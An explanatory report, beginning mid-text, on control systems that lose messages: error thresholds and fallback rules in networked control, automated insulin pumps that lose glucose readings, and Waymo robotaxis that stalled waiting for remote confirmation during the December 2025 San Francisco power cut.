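Each missed measurement multiplies the squared prediction error by a², or 1.44. If measurements arrive with probability λ, the chance of missing n in a row is (1−λ)ⁿ. The contribution of long outages to the average therefore changes by a factor of 1.44·(1−λ) with each further step, and the average is finite only if this factor is below 1. The critical arrival rate is

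1 − 1/a² ≈ 0.31.

Sinopoli and colleagues proved that unstable linear systems have such a threshold, below which the expected squared error grows without bound. The formula is exact for systems with one state variable. For systems with several, a is the growth factor of the fastest-growing mode, and the true threshold can be higher than the formula gives.

The error rises steeply near the threshold. With exact measurements, the expected squared prediction error is 1/(1 − 1.44·(1−λ)). It is 1 if every measurement arrives, 3.6 if 50% arrive, 7.4 if 40% arrive and about 156 if 31% arrive. Sinopoli and colleagues plotted the error of a system with a = −1.25, whose threshold is 0.36, and it was about a thousand times smaller above the threshold than below it.

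The system can be close to its target some of the time even when its average error is infinite. At an arrival rate of 25%, a measurement still arrives every fourth step on average and resets the error. The average diverges because of rare long outages, whose errors grow faster than their probability shrinks. Changing the controller gain would not help, since the prediction error does not depend on the commands.

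Real outages often come in bursts, and then the overall arrival rate can be misleading. According to Hespanha and Mesquita, in *Networked Control Systems*, the condition for keeping the expected squared error bounded under burst losses is that the chance of an outage ending at the next step exceeds the same 0.31. Suppose a link delivers 90% of measurements but its outages last five steps on average. The chance that an outage ends at the next step is then only 0.2, so the expected squared error is unbounded. A link that loses half its messages independently would be better for this system. Bursts can also break the separation, because the best command may then depend on the pattern of past losses.

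### Lost commands: zero or hold

Suppose that every measurement arrives, but the network loses each command with probability ν. When a command is lost, the actuator's two simplest fallbacks are to set the input to zero and to hold the last command it received. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, found that other researchers had mostly chosen zero because it made the equations easier. An argument for holding is that the right command now is probably close to the right command a moment ago.

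Schenato compared the total cost of returning to the target from a deviation of 1, without noise. If acting is free, the cost is the sum of all the squared deviations. Let L be the controller gain, so that the controller sends u = L·x, and let s be the expected total cost from a deviation of 1. With an actuator that falls back to zero,

s = 1 + ν·a²·s + (1−ν)·(a + L)²·s.

The three terms are the present cost, the future cost if the command is lost, and the future cost if it arrives. The last term is zero when L = −a = −1.2, so s = 1/(1 − νa²), which is 3.57 at 50% loss. The best gain does not depend on the loss rate, because the gain affects the future cost only when the command arrives.

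With an actuator that holds, the future depends both on the deviation x and on the held input h. The expected cost has the form v₁x² + 2v₁₂xh + v₂h². If the next command is lost, the deviation becomes ax + h and the actuator still holds h. Matching the coefficients on both sides gives v₁₂ = 1.5·v₁ and v₂ = 4·v₁ for 50% loss. If a command u does arrive, the future cost is therefore

v₁·[(1.2x)² + 5·(1.2x)·u + 8u²].

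The best command is u = −0.375x, which reduces the future cost to 0.315·v₁x². Averaging over arrived and lost messages gives v₁ = 1 + 0.5·1.44·v₁ + 0.5·0.315·v₁, so the total cost is 8.16, more than twice the cost with zero.

The gain shrinks from −1.2 to −0.375 because the actuator may keep applying a command after it should have been replaced. A command of −1.2 would take a deviation of 1 exactly to the target. But if the network loses the next two commands, the actuator applies −1.2 twice more and pushes the deviation to −1.2 and then −2.64. A weaker command limits this overshoot. The reduction in gain depends on the actuator repeating the last command it received, and would disappear with a different fallback.

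Holding can do better when inputs are heavily penalized. The table gives the costs from Schenato's equations, first with no penalty on the input and then with a penalty of 10u² on the input that the actuator applies.

| Commands lost | Free input: zero | Free input: hold | Costly input: zero | Costly input: hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.17 | 1.35 | 7.81 | 7.42 |
| 50% | 3.57 | 8.16 | 20.99 | 18.26 |
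| 65% | 15.6 | 95.6 | 86.2 | 148.4 |

A controller whose objective penalizes its actions spreads a correction over many steps. Without losses, it would answer a deviation of 10 with commands of −4.9, −3.5, −2.5 and −1.8, each about 71% of the one before. If a command is lost, repeating the previous one is closer to the planned command than applying zero. Suppose the first command arrives and reduces the deviation to 7.1. If the next two are lost, the deviation falls to −0.5 when the actuator holds the last command and grows to 10.3 when it applies zero. But the held command keeps pushing in the same direction after the deviation has passed zero. After five losses the deviation is −18.6 with hold and 17.7 with zero, and hold does worse from then on. Runs of losses this long are rare at 10% loss and common at 65%.

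The loss rate also changes how strongly the controller should act, and the direction of the change depends on the actuator's fallback. In the costly case with a zero fallback, the best gain strengthens from −0.49 without losses to −0.81 at 50% losses and −1.08 at 65%, because the commands that arrive have to make up for those that don't. With a hold fallback, the best gain weakens from −0.49 to −0.33 at 50% and −0.23 at 65%.

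A controller may not know the loss rate. *Learning Control for LQR with Unknown Packet Loss Rate Using Finite Channel Samples* (2025) estimates it from a limited number of messages. When input carries no penalty and the fallback is zero, the controller doesn't need the estimate, because −1.2 is the best gain at any loss rate.

Neither fallback stabilises the system if the network loses more than 69% of commands. Until the first command arrives, both actuators apply zero. If each command is lost with probability ν, an initial run of n losses has probability νⁿ and multiplies the squared deviation by 1.44ⁿ, so the expected cost is infinite once ν reaches 1/1.44, or 0.694. This loss rate is equivalent to a 31% arrival rate, the same threshold as for measurements.

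An actuator can also store a plan. Hespanha and Mesquita describe controllers that send several future commands in each message, so that the actuator can use the planned command when a newer one fails to arrive. In the example where input is penalized, the actuator would continue with −3.5, −2.5 and −1.8 instead of repeating −4.9 or applying nothing. The zero fallback does so well when input is not penalized because the plan in that case is one full correction followed by zeros. A stored plan is open loop, so it cannot respond to disturbances that arise after the controller sends it.

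### Lost acknowledgements

So far the controller has always known what the actuator did. Now suppose that it sends a command u and then receives neither a measurement nor an acknowledgement, much as a piece of software may get no reply to a request. The actuator falls back to zero if the command is lost. On average it has therefore applied (1−ν)·u, and the uncertainty about this input has a variance of

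ν(1−ν)·u².

At 30% loss, a command of −10 has an average effect of −7, with a standard deviation of 4.6. The loss acts like an unknown plant gain of either 1 or 0. Larger commands create more uncertainty about the state, so how strongly the controller should act depends on the quality of its estimate, and estimation and control can no longer be treated separately.

Imer, Yüksel and Başar (2006), in *Optimal control of LTI systems over unreliable communication links*, worked out the best controller with and without acknowledgements for systems with exact measurements. They call the two arrangements TCP and UDP, after the internet protocols that do and do not confirm delivery. For the system here, with free input, the best gain without acknowledgements is

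−a·K / (K + α·β·P),

where α is the loss rate for commands and β the loss rate for measurements. K and P are positive numbers that express how much a deviation and a prediction error will cost in the future. With acknowledgements, the term α·β·P disappears and the gain is −a.

This extra term is zero if either link is perfect. If every measurement arrives, the next one shows whether the command took effect, so an acknowledgement adds no information. An acknowledgement is also redundant if every command arrives, because the controller already knows the command got through. The controller needs to act less only if it can lose both a command and the measurement that would have revealed the loss.

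When 30% of messages are lost in each direction, the equations give a gain of −1.2 and an average cost of 2.70 per step with acknowledgements. Without them, the gain is −1.05, so the controller acts 12% less strongly, and the cost is still 22% higher, at 3.30. Imer and colleagues found a larger difference for a system whose deviation doubles at every step, with 15% of commands and 10% of measurements lost. In 1,000 simulated runs, the average cost was 15.77 with acknowledgements and 25.44 without.

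Acknowledgements also allow the system to tolerate more losses. With them, the two links have independent thresholds, and each can lose up to 69% of its messages. The limits depend on each other when there are no acknowledgements, and if both links have the same loss rate, Imer's equations have a finite solution only up to about 53%. *Foundations of Control and Estimation over Lossy Networks* (Schenato, Sinopoli and colleagues, 2007) showed that the range of loss rates a controller can survive is strictly smaller without acknowledgements.

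*Optimal Control of Systems with Multichannel Packet Loss* (Casbolt, Jones and Esnaola, 2019) offers a proof that a controller without acknowledgements always has higher costs and smaller commands than one with them. The proof assumes that every measurement arrives, and in that case Imer's equations show no difference between the two controllers. The results conflict because the paper leaves out the variance ν(1−ν)u² for the controller with acknowledgements, although that controller must also choose a command before it knows whether the command will arrive.

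A single step shows the problem. With no penalty on the size of the command and 50% loss, their formula for the controller with acknowledgements gives a command of −2.4x. The deviation becomes −1.2x if the command arrives and 1.2x if it doesn't. The expected squared deviation is therefore 1.44x², the same as with no action, while a command of −1.2x would halve it. A weaker version of their conclusion is certainly true. Acknowledgements cannot worsen the best performance a controller can achieve, because it can always ignore them. Imer's results show that this best performance is worse without them when both links lose messages.

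Schenato and colleagues showed that when measurements are noisy and commands aren't acknowledged, the best command is generally not proportional to any estimate of the state. Each command may or may not have arrived, so ten of them leave 1,024 possible histories, which the controller has to weigh against the noisy measurements. The size of a command affects how well it can do this. From a deviation of 10, a command of −10 leads to about 2 if it arrives and 12 if it doesn't, and the controller can easily tell these apart using a sensor with a standard error of 1. A command of −1 leads to 11 or 12, which it can barely distinguish with the same sensor. Larger commands create more uncertainty but also make it easier to resolve, so the case for acting less is weaker than it is with exact measurements or no measurements.

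Garone, Sinopoli and Casavola found in *LQG Control Over Lossy TCP-like Networks With Probabilistic Packet Acknowledgements* that losing even some of the acknowledgements causes this difficulty. When acknowledgements are unreliable, Hespanha and Mesquita recommend putting the controller next to the actuator. Then only the measurements have to cross the network, and the separation holds again.

### Non-linear systems

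The separation depends on the action not affecting what the controller will learn. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) examines systems in which the action changes the measurement. Suppose the sensor reports u·x plus noise, where u is the command and x is the true deviation. Once the predicted deviation reaches zero, a controller designed by separation sends a command of zero, so it receives only noise while the true deviation grows by 20% per step.

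The paper finds that the separated controller can be optimal, suboptimal or even at a local maximum of the function it is meant to minimize, where a small change in either direction would be an improvement. The common method of repeatedly approximating a non-linear system with a linear one around the current estimate doesn't help here, because it arrives at the same separated controller after one step. Keeping full gain during an outage is therefore safe advice only where the measurements don't depend on the action, or where the controller can subtract the action's effect on them.

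### Hard limits

A quadratic cost penalizes large deviations heavily but doesn't account for the limits of real actuators, which can make a deviation impossible to correct. Suppose the actuator cannot apply more than 1 in either direction. At a deviation of 5, the system's own growth adds 1 per step, so the strongest command only keeps the deviation constant. Beyond 5, the deviation keeps growing even if every message arrives. Without commands, the system passes this point in nine steps from a deviation of 1, but in only three from a deviation of 3. A controller that expects an outage should therefore bring the system close to the target beforehand, even if this means acting more strongly than the quadratic cost would justify.

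Safety limits also change what the controller should do while measurements are missing. Suppose the deviation must stay below 10, negative deviations are harmless, and the designer wants three standard deviations between the predicted deviation and the limit. The prediction must then be below 7 one step after the last measurement, below 1.8 after four steps, and below −0.3 after five. From that point the controller has to aim below its target, and further below it the longer the outage lasts. If −10 is also a limit, no command can keep the margin on both sides after five steps, so the system needs a measurement or a fallback that is safe without one.

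The right margin depends on how long the current outage has lasted. A margin based on the long-run average error can be far too small. With half of the measurements arriving and free input, the deviation has a standard deviation of 1.89. It exceeds five times this value about once in 350 steps, because long outages produce much larger errors than short ones. Under a normal distribution, this would happen about once in 1.7 million steps. In the talk *Control over wireless*, Schenato (2021) describes a proof that lossy measurements of an unstable system always produce such heavy tails. He and his colleagues also found that the difference from a normal distribution can be very small for realistic systems at well-chosen transmission rates, so the example here, with half of the measurements missing, is severe.

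Schenato himself says the theory of lossy networks has had little effect on industry, partly because researchers asked when the average squared error stays finite. He expects future applications to need guarantees that a system stays within its limits. The assumption that losses are independent is also doubtful. Losses measured on a Wi-Fi link carrying 1,000 messages per second were neither independent nor of the simplest burst type.

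Schenato and his colleagues used this link to control a balancing robot, a small home-made version of the Segway, from a separate computer amid interference from other networks. The controller received no acknowledgements, but they kept its commands at full strength. It treated every command as delivered, filled in missing measurements from its model, and sent a series of future commands in each message so that the robot always had a recent plan to follow. Commands were often lost, but the stored plans kept the applied commands close to the intended ones, and the robot stayed upright.

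## An insulin pump that loses its glucose sensor

Like Schenato's balancing robot, an automated insulin pump stores a plan for outages. But the pump's outages can last for hours, and it cannot take back a dose.

People with type 1 diabetes do not produce insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the body's cells. A pump can supply insulin through a small tube under the skin. The review *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps to automatically tune the basal infusion* describes two kinds of dose. A small basal dose flows all day and keeps glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL as long as nothing disturbs the glucose level. A bolus is a larger dose that covers a meal or brings down high glucose.

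An ordinary pump delivers basal insulin at rates the user has programmed for each time of day, which makes it an open-loop controller. An automated system adds a glucose sensor under the skin and software that adjusts the rate. Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025) describes one such system. Every five minutes, the software predicts the user's glucose an hour ahead and sets the next dose. It increases, reduces or pauses delivery from an "adaptive rate", which it calculates from the user's total daily insulin in recent weeks. It always pauses insulin after a reading below 60 mg/dL.

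Control-IQ, the software in Tandem Diabetes Care's pumps, predicts glucose levels 30 minutes ahead. In its standard setting, it reduces the basal rate when it predicts 112.5 mg/dL or less, can cut it to zero at 70, and increases it at 160. At 180, it can add a correction bolus of up to 6 units, at most once an hour. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G also adjusts its dose every five minutes. Users of all three systems still have to request a bolus when they eat.

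### When the readings stop

Readings often stop for ordinary reasons, such as a new sensor warming up, the user's body blocking the radio signal, or the user getting into a swimming pool. Tandem's guide describes 10-minute losses as normal, which is probably one reason Omnipod 5 and Control-IQ don't switch to a fallback until they have gone 20 minutes without a reading. During those 20 minutes, Control-IQ continues to adjust the basal rate and can still give correction boluses. Its last prediction reached 30 minutes ahead, so it still has a forecast for the present.

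| System | Insulin without readings | Alert | Return to full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 | after 20 minutes, the lower of the adaptive and programmed rates | "Limited" on the screen at 20 minutes, alarm after an hour | when readings return |
| Control-IQ | after 20 minutes, the programmed rate, up to 3 units an hour | out-of-range alert, repeated every 5 minutes | when readings return |
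| MiniMed 780G | a rate based on past delivery for up to four hours, then the programmed rate | banner with a countdown when the user needs to act | after an exit, usually when the user enters a blood glucose value |

Tandem Diabetes Care's *Using Personal Profiles with Control-IQ Technology* gives the same 20-minute rule and the same cap. The cap affects only people with high insulin needs. Someone with a programmed rate of 4 units an hour gets only 3 during an outage and has to turn Control-IQ off to get the full amount.

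Of the three, only the 780G limits how long its first fallback can last. According to MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard feature*, the pump bases basal delivery on past insulin instead of sensor readings for four hours, then leaves its automated mode, SmartGuard. It then uses the manual settings, and MiniMed's *SmartGuard technology* says that entering a blood glucose reading is usually enough to return to SmartGuard. Omnipod 5, by contrast, can stay in its Limited state until the readings come back or the user switches to manual mode.

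A comparison by ADCES (2026), the US association of diabetes educators, covers two other designs. The twiist pump returns to programmed rates within 30 minutes. The iLet pump prompts the user to enter blood glucose readings from a finger-stick meter in place of the missing sensor readings.

### Why neither zero nor normal operation is safe for long

Suppose a person needs 0.9 units of basal insulin an hour, and each extra unit eventually lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL. Their last reading was 220 mg/dL, and the software had raised the rate to 2.5 units an hour before the sensor failed. The table shows roughly how much three responses would change their glucose, compared with giving 0.9 units an hour.

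| Response | Insulin error per hour | After 20 minutes | After 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last rate | 1.6 units extra | −27 mg/dL | −320 mg/dL |
| Stop | 0.9 units short | +15 mg/dL | +180 mg/dL |
| Use a programmed rate that is 0.2 too high | 0.2 units extra | −3 mg/dL | −40 mg/dL |

At first, the raised rate is the best of the three, because this person's glucose is too high. After about 80 minutes, the pump has given enough extra insulin to bring their glucose down to 110 mg/dL, and any extra after that is an overdose. A working sensor would show the fall, and the software would reduce the rate. If the pump held its last command, as some actuators do when a network loses messages, it would keep delivering insulin at the raised rate. The body doesn't really respond this linearly, but the order of the three responses after four hours would be the same for most plausible numbers.

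Rapid-acting insulin works most strongly after about an hour and stays active for several hours. An overdose can therefore become dangerous within about an hour, and Insulet warns that severe hypoglycemia (low glucose) can lead to seizures, loss of consciousness or death. Too little insulin usually takes several hours to do serious harm, but pump users have no long-acting insulin to fall back on if delivery stops, because the pump contains only rapid-acting insulin (Tandem Diabetes Care, *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ+ Technology*). Their glucose then rises, and they can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

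Because of the delay, insulin delivered before the sensor fails also affects glucose afterward. If the pump gave a 3-unit correction just before the last reading, this person's glucose will fall by about 150 mg/dL over the next few hours, even if the pump now stops. The pump can allow for this without a sensor because it keeps a running estimate of "insulin on board", the insulin that is still active. But the estimate is based on what the pump delivered, which may not have reached the body. Tandem's guide warns that if users take the pump off without suspending delivery, Control-IQ continues to dose. A leaking tube causes the same problem, because the pump can't confirm whether insulin arrives.

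A pump can add insulin but can't remove it. It can make up for giving too little once the sensor readings resume, but if it has given too much, the user has to eat sugar or get an injection of glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, and a user who is asleep may not notice in time. A target of 110 mg/dL is also closer to the lower limit of the normal range (70) than to the upper one (180). In the lossy-network example with a quadratic cost, a less accurate estimate of the state was no reason to act less strongly. It is a reason for the pump to do so, because errors in one direction are worse and harder to correct.

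The trial protocol *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control* specifies that the system starts preprogrammed insulin delivery within 30 minutes if sensor readings are unavailable, which limits both under-delivery and over-delivery. The protocol's other safeguard, a pump feature that suspends insulin when glucose is low, also needs sensor readings, so it fails in the same outage as the automation.

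### The lower of two rates

Every five minutes, Omnipod 5 compares its adaptive rate with the programmed rate and delivers the lower one. If the programmed rate is 0.9 units an hour, the user gets 0.9 when the adaptive rate is 1.2, and 0.5 when it is 0.5.

Using the lower of the two rates is a simple way to favor the less dangerous error. Suppose each rate is equally likely to be too high or too low, and their errors are independent. Either rate alone would give too much insulin half the time. The lower one is too high only when both are, which happens a quarter of the time, so the user gets too little insulin three-quarters of the time. That's a reasonable trade if the shortfalls are small and the outage is short. But if the user in the first example needs 1.2 units an hour, an eight-hour outage leaves them 2.4 units short, enough to raise their glucose by about 120 mg/dL.

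The two rates aren't always independent. With a user's first pod (Insulet's disposable pump), the software has no insulin history, so it estimates the adaptive rate from the programmed one. If the programmed rate is too high, the adaptive rate probably is too, and taking the lower of the two gives little protection.

The same preference appears in how Omnipod 5 uses its last reading. If it had increased insulin before the sensor failed, the increase ends within 20 minutes. If it had paused insulin, the pause can last up to an hour. Insulin then resumes at the lower of the two rates, because a longer pause would start to risk high blood sugar.

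### Settings that matter only in an outage

*Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* warns that when automation fails and a pump falls back to its programmed rate, a badly set rate can expose users to persistently low or high glucose. The paper says that all existing automated systems revert to the preset rate. This is slightly oversimplified, because the 780G first uses past delivery and Omnipod 5 may use its lower adaptive rate, but the concern still applies to all three systems.

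The risk from an outdated programmed rate may be greater with Omnipod 5 and the 780G, because their programmed rates don't affect normal automated dosing, apart from the estimate for a user's first pod. A user whose needs have changed could keep an old program for months without noticing a problem, then depend on it during a night without a sensor. Control-IQ adjusts from the programmed rate every day, so a bad setting is more likely to show up while the sensor is still working.

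Basal fallbacks don't cover meals either. Working automation can partly correct for a forgotten bolus or a bad estimate of the carbohydrates in a meal. During an outage the pump can't detect the rise in glucose, so users have to notice and correct it themselves.

### Readings that arrive but are wrong

All these fallbacks start when readings are missing. A wrong reading can be more dangerous because the software continues to act on it. Insulet warns that falsely high readings can cause severe hypoglycemia and that falsely low ones can suspend insulin long enough to cause ketoacidosis. In *Automated Insulin Delivery with Remote Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Hospitalized Patients*, a trial of Omnipod 5 with 18 patients, one patient's sensor read 75 to 175 mg/dL below the finger-stick value on two consecutive checks, with no reported harm. If a sensor reads 150 mg/dL too low, a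 patient at 200 mg/dL appears to be at 50, and the pump withholds insulin that the patient needs.

Omnipod 5 has a partial defense. If it has paused insulin for a long time and the readings have hardly changed, it sounds an alarm and asks the user to check their glucose with a meter. On pods with newer software, it also switches to the Limited state until the user responds. The software compares the expected effect of its own action with the measured effect, and when they disagree, it treats the sensor much as if it had failed. The readings may still be right, for example if the user's low glucose hasn't responded to treatment. Restarting insulin could then do harm, so the user's response matters.

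Omnipod 5 waits an hour before sounding its missing-readings alarm, then repeats it every 15 minutes until the user acknowledges it. Control-IQ repeats its alert every five minutes. Users can turn that alert off, though Tandem recommends leaving it on. Earlier alerts give a sleeping user more time to act but also go off for more outages that would have ended by themselves. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* recommends that users should always be able to tell whether automation is working, and that it should be possible to stop automation safely for at least 15 minutes, which is close to the 20-minute waits.

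### How often automation stops

*Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump Therapy* reports a randomized crossover trial with 36 participants. During the automated phase, sensor readings were available 91.6% of the time, and the system ran in closed-loop mode 90.2% of the time. Participants therefore spent an average of about two hours and 20 minutes a day without automation, and missing readings could account for most of that time.

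*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* system followed people who used open-source software at home. Among the 481 who provided data for six months, the median participant used a sensor 96% of the time, and the software was adjusting the basal rate at least 83% of the time. The other 17% can't all be counted as downtime, because the device data couldn't show whether automation was on or off. Connectivity and communication problems made up 27% of the issues participants reported. Another 77 people stopped providing data. If some of them left because the system kept disconnecting, these results make it look more reliable than it was.

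In the hospital trial, the median patient spent 95% of the time in automated mode. This figure may overstate how often the pump had glucose readings, because Omnipod 5 counts its Limited state as automated mode.

Finding out what happens to glucose during the gaps is much harder. A failed sensor can't record the user's glucose, so averages based on sensor readings leave out these hours. When only the radio link to the pump fails, a phone or separate receiver may still collect readings, but such outages may not be typical.

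A simple comparison of glucose with and without automation would also be misleading, because interruptions don't happen at random. They are more likely when someone is swimming or changing a sensor, and swimming lowers glucose in many people whatever the pump does. People who often lose their connection may also differ in how closely they manage their diabetes. If glucose is worse around outages, the cause may be the fallback or the circumstances that led to the outage. Good results wouldn't prove that the fallback works either, since users who heard the alarm may have checked their glucose and corrected it themselves.

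A better test would withhold readings from the pump at random times while a second monitor continued to record. Researchers could then directly compare how long the lower-of-two rule and the programmed rate each keep glucose within safe limits. The best indirect evidence for the programmed rate is that people with ordinary pumps use it all the time, but they also check their glucose and know that no software is checking it for them.

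## Driverless cars that wait for a person to confirm

A driverless taxi at an unlit traffic signal may wait for a person's permission to go, whereas an insulin pump that stops receiving glucose readings switches to a fixed rate after 20 minutes. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many taxis run by Waymo, the leading US operator, waited that they added to traffic jams and blocked buses and emergency crews.

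Waymo (2026) explained its rule for dark traffic signals in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services. Its cars treat these signals as four-way stops. In some cases the software first requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed, and the car waits for the answer. The filing mentions no time limit after which the car would proceed without an answer. The car still has state feedback because its sensors keep working, but it lacks a person's approval, which the rule requires before the action instead of after it.

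According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the remote workers answer specific questions, and the software can reject their advice. They don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. A message typically takes 150 milliseconds to reach a US center and 250 to reach one abroad, so when a car waits for minutes, it is probably because no worker is free.

### The evening of 20 December

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. At a regulatory conference in January, Waymo cited trade secrets in declining to say how many cars had stalled or when, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Waymo released the main figures in its filing three weeks later. The city replied in February with SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represents the views of the fire, police and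 emergency departments. The table combines the two accounts.

| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 12 pm | First signals go dark; cars cross them without notable trouble for some hours | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| about 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
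| about 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call about a Waymo car blocking a fire crew; they are still on hold at 5:53 | SFMTA |
| about 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall | Waymo |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives most of its reports about driverless cars | SFMTA |

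Waymo doesn't explain why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed. The sun sets just before 5 pm in San Francisco in late December, so darkness may have made the intersections harder to read, or evening traffic may have made them busier.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of these the car drove on by itself. After the rest, someone retrieved the car, including some cars that had parked out of the way of traffic. According to Waymo's blog post about the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than 23 long stops per 100 crossings. The actual rate was lower because the count also includes stops due to congestion, erratic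 drivers and routine situations such as a crowded merge.

The 96% figure shows how the stops ended but not how long they lasted. A car that drove on after three minutes counts the same as one that took forty. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes that Waymo declined at a city hearing in March to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Some cars in the count may also not have needed help. The commission defines these stops as ones where the car cannot proceed without outside assistance, but Waymo points out that it isn't always possible to tell whether the assistance was necessary.

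### What the city recorded

Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a public transit vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed 41 minutes.

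The company and the city agree fairly well on how many cars needed retrieval. Four percent of 1,593 stops is about 64, and SFCTA gives at least 63. However, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the officials who told the hearing that people had moved more than 60 cars relied at least partly on Waymo's data, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. SFCTA also confuses stops with cars when it writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, since Waymo had only 829 in the area.

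Waymo and the city disagree about how often first responders had to move a car themselves. Waymo knew of two cases, and the city found at least four. The city thinks its records miss many incidents because its staff were busy with the emergency. It also says it cannot easily separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut. The firefighters' encounter at 2:20 pm came well before the surge in requests, so an unanswered request may not have caused that stop.

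Waymo called the outage a novel challenge, which is fair for the number of dark signals, but the hotline had failed before. SFMTA writes that during another emergency in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and that Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### A queue with too few people

A modest rise in requests can make the wait for a worker much longer. The numbers below are illustrative, because Waymo hasn't published the rate of requests or the number of workers who were answering them. Suppose ten workers are on duty and each takes a minute on average to answer a request, so together they can answer ten a minute. If eight requests a minute arrive at random times, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 12 seconds before a worker is free. At nine and a half requests a minute,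 the average wait is about 1 minute 40 seconds.

Suppose a power cut raises the rate to 12 requests a minute. The workers fall behind by two requests every minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting. The newest request will wait 12 minutes for a worker, and every further minute of the surge adds 12 seconds to the wait, even though the workers are as fast as before. If the rate then drops back to eight, they can clear only two requests a minute from the backlog, so they need another hour to catch up.

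A real backlog can't grow like this forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If 800 cars make 12 requests a minute when all are moving, the queue levels off at about 133 cars. But stationary cars cause congestion, which can strand other cars and lead to more requests.

The slow recovery might help explain why most reports reached the city after Waymo suspended its service. The suspension stopped new trips, but the cars still had to park or return to the depot, and some probably had to cross more dark signals on the way. Residents may also have reported some cars late.

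The queue weakens the case for asking, because a longer wait holds up more traffic without making the confirmation more useful. A confirmation makes a crossing somewhat safer, and this benefit is about the same however long the answer takes. Asking causes almost no delay when the answer comes within a few seconds, so the rule is sensible even if the software is nearly always right. If the answer takes 12 minutes, the car blocks everyone behind it for the same small gain in safety. The rule applies equally in both cases unless someone has built in a time limit or a way to measure the delay.

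### Failures shared across a fleet

Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars, according to *Advice, not control*. That can be enough if different cars need help at different times. Suppose each car needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average 30 cars need help at any moment, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the number almost never reaches 70. But if a power cut makes 829 cars in one city need help 10% of the time, the average for the whole fleet rises to about 105. The staff is then too small, even though more than 95% of the cars need no help.

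The cars run the same software and faced the same dark signals, so they tended to make the same choice. Human drivers vary more. Some hesitate and others go too soon, but they don't all wait for an answer from the same office. Testing one car at a time could therefore show that the rule was safe and still miss the problem of many cars waiting for confirmation at once. Waymo wrote in its blog post that it had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution" and that they had worked during smaller outages.

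Shared software also makes repairs faster. Once Waymo had a better rule for dark signals, it could send it to the whole fleet.

### When stopping counts as safe

Vehicle standards use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that a driverless car should reach when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may stop in its lane or first move out of traffic. In the terms this report uses for other systems, stopping in the lane is a halt, and moving out of traffic first is a fallback that ends in a halt.

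*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, draws on answers from seven driverless-car companies about their remote staff. Several said that if a car can't communicate with a remote worker in time, it often goes to a minimal risk condition, typically at the side of the road. The senator's office notes that this assumes the car can get there without the worker's guidance.

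Many of the Waymo cars stopped at intersections instead. One possible reason is that the radio link still worked, so the software had no sign of a failure and kept waiting. Another is that a car at the front of a line often has no free space beside the road. A car stopped in an intersection may have a low risk of crashing, but the definition doesn't cover the 40 minutes an ambulance loses behind it.

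### What changed afterward

Waymo's main change was to reduce how often its cars ask for confirmation. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there can cross dark signals without asking. Without this information, a signal might look dark to a car because the power is out or because its cameras have failed to see the light. If the car knows that the whole district has lost power, a power cut becomes much more likely, and a remote worker has less to add.

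Waymo also set up internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so its staff can react earlier. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes Waymo's Sam Cooper as saying that the company now keeps a line of communication open during large events. According to SFCTA, Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to rank problems by urgency.

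The blackout marker works only if someone notices the outage and the message reaches the cars. An earthquake that also knocked out the mobile network could block both the message and the confirmation, and the car would again need its own rule for what to do without an answer. More workers would shorten the queue, but their answers can also be wrong. The senator's office cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car, relying on incorrect information from a remote worker, illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out.

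Waymo argued in its filing that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its rulemaking. The city asked for mandatory emergency plans that scale with fleet size. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, covers permits, exemptions, airports and the disclosure of operating areas. Its list of issues does not include stalled cars or emergency planning.

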